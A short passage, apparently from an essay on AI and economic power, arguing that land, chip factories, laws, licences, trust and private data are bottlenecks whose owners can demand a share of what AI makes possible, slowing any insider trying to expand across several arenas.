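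AI can't yet supply most of the physical inputs. It can't create land or minerals, and robots can't yet generally replace construction workers, technicians and soldiers. AI can help design power stations and chip factories, but somebody still has to build them. A new chip factory can't be ready next month, so an insider in a hurry has to use existing ones.

Other missing inputs, such as new laws and banking licenses, depend on people's consent. Customers and allies may want years of good conduct before they trust a company with their money or secrets. Private data belong to whoever collected them. A model can generate its own practice problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it can't deduce what a rival's customers bought last year.

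The owners of these inputs can ask for a share of whatever the AI makes possible. In Teece's theory, profits go to whoever controls the bottleneck. If several companies have comparable models but few sites have enough electricity to run them, the owners of those sites can make the companies bid against one another. An insider with exclusive access has a stronger position, because the site owners can't get the same capability from anyone else. But a company that wants to enter five arenas has to reach agreements with the owners of scarce inputs in all five, and any of them can hold out for more.
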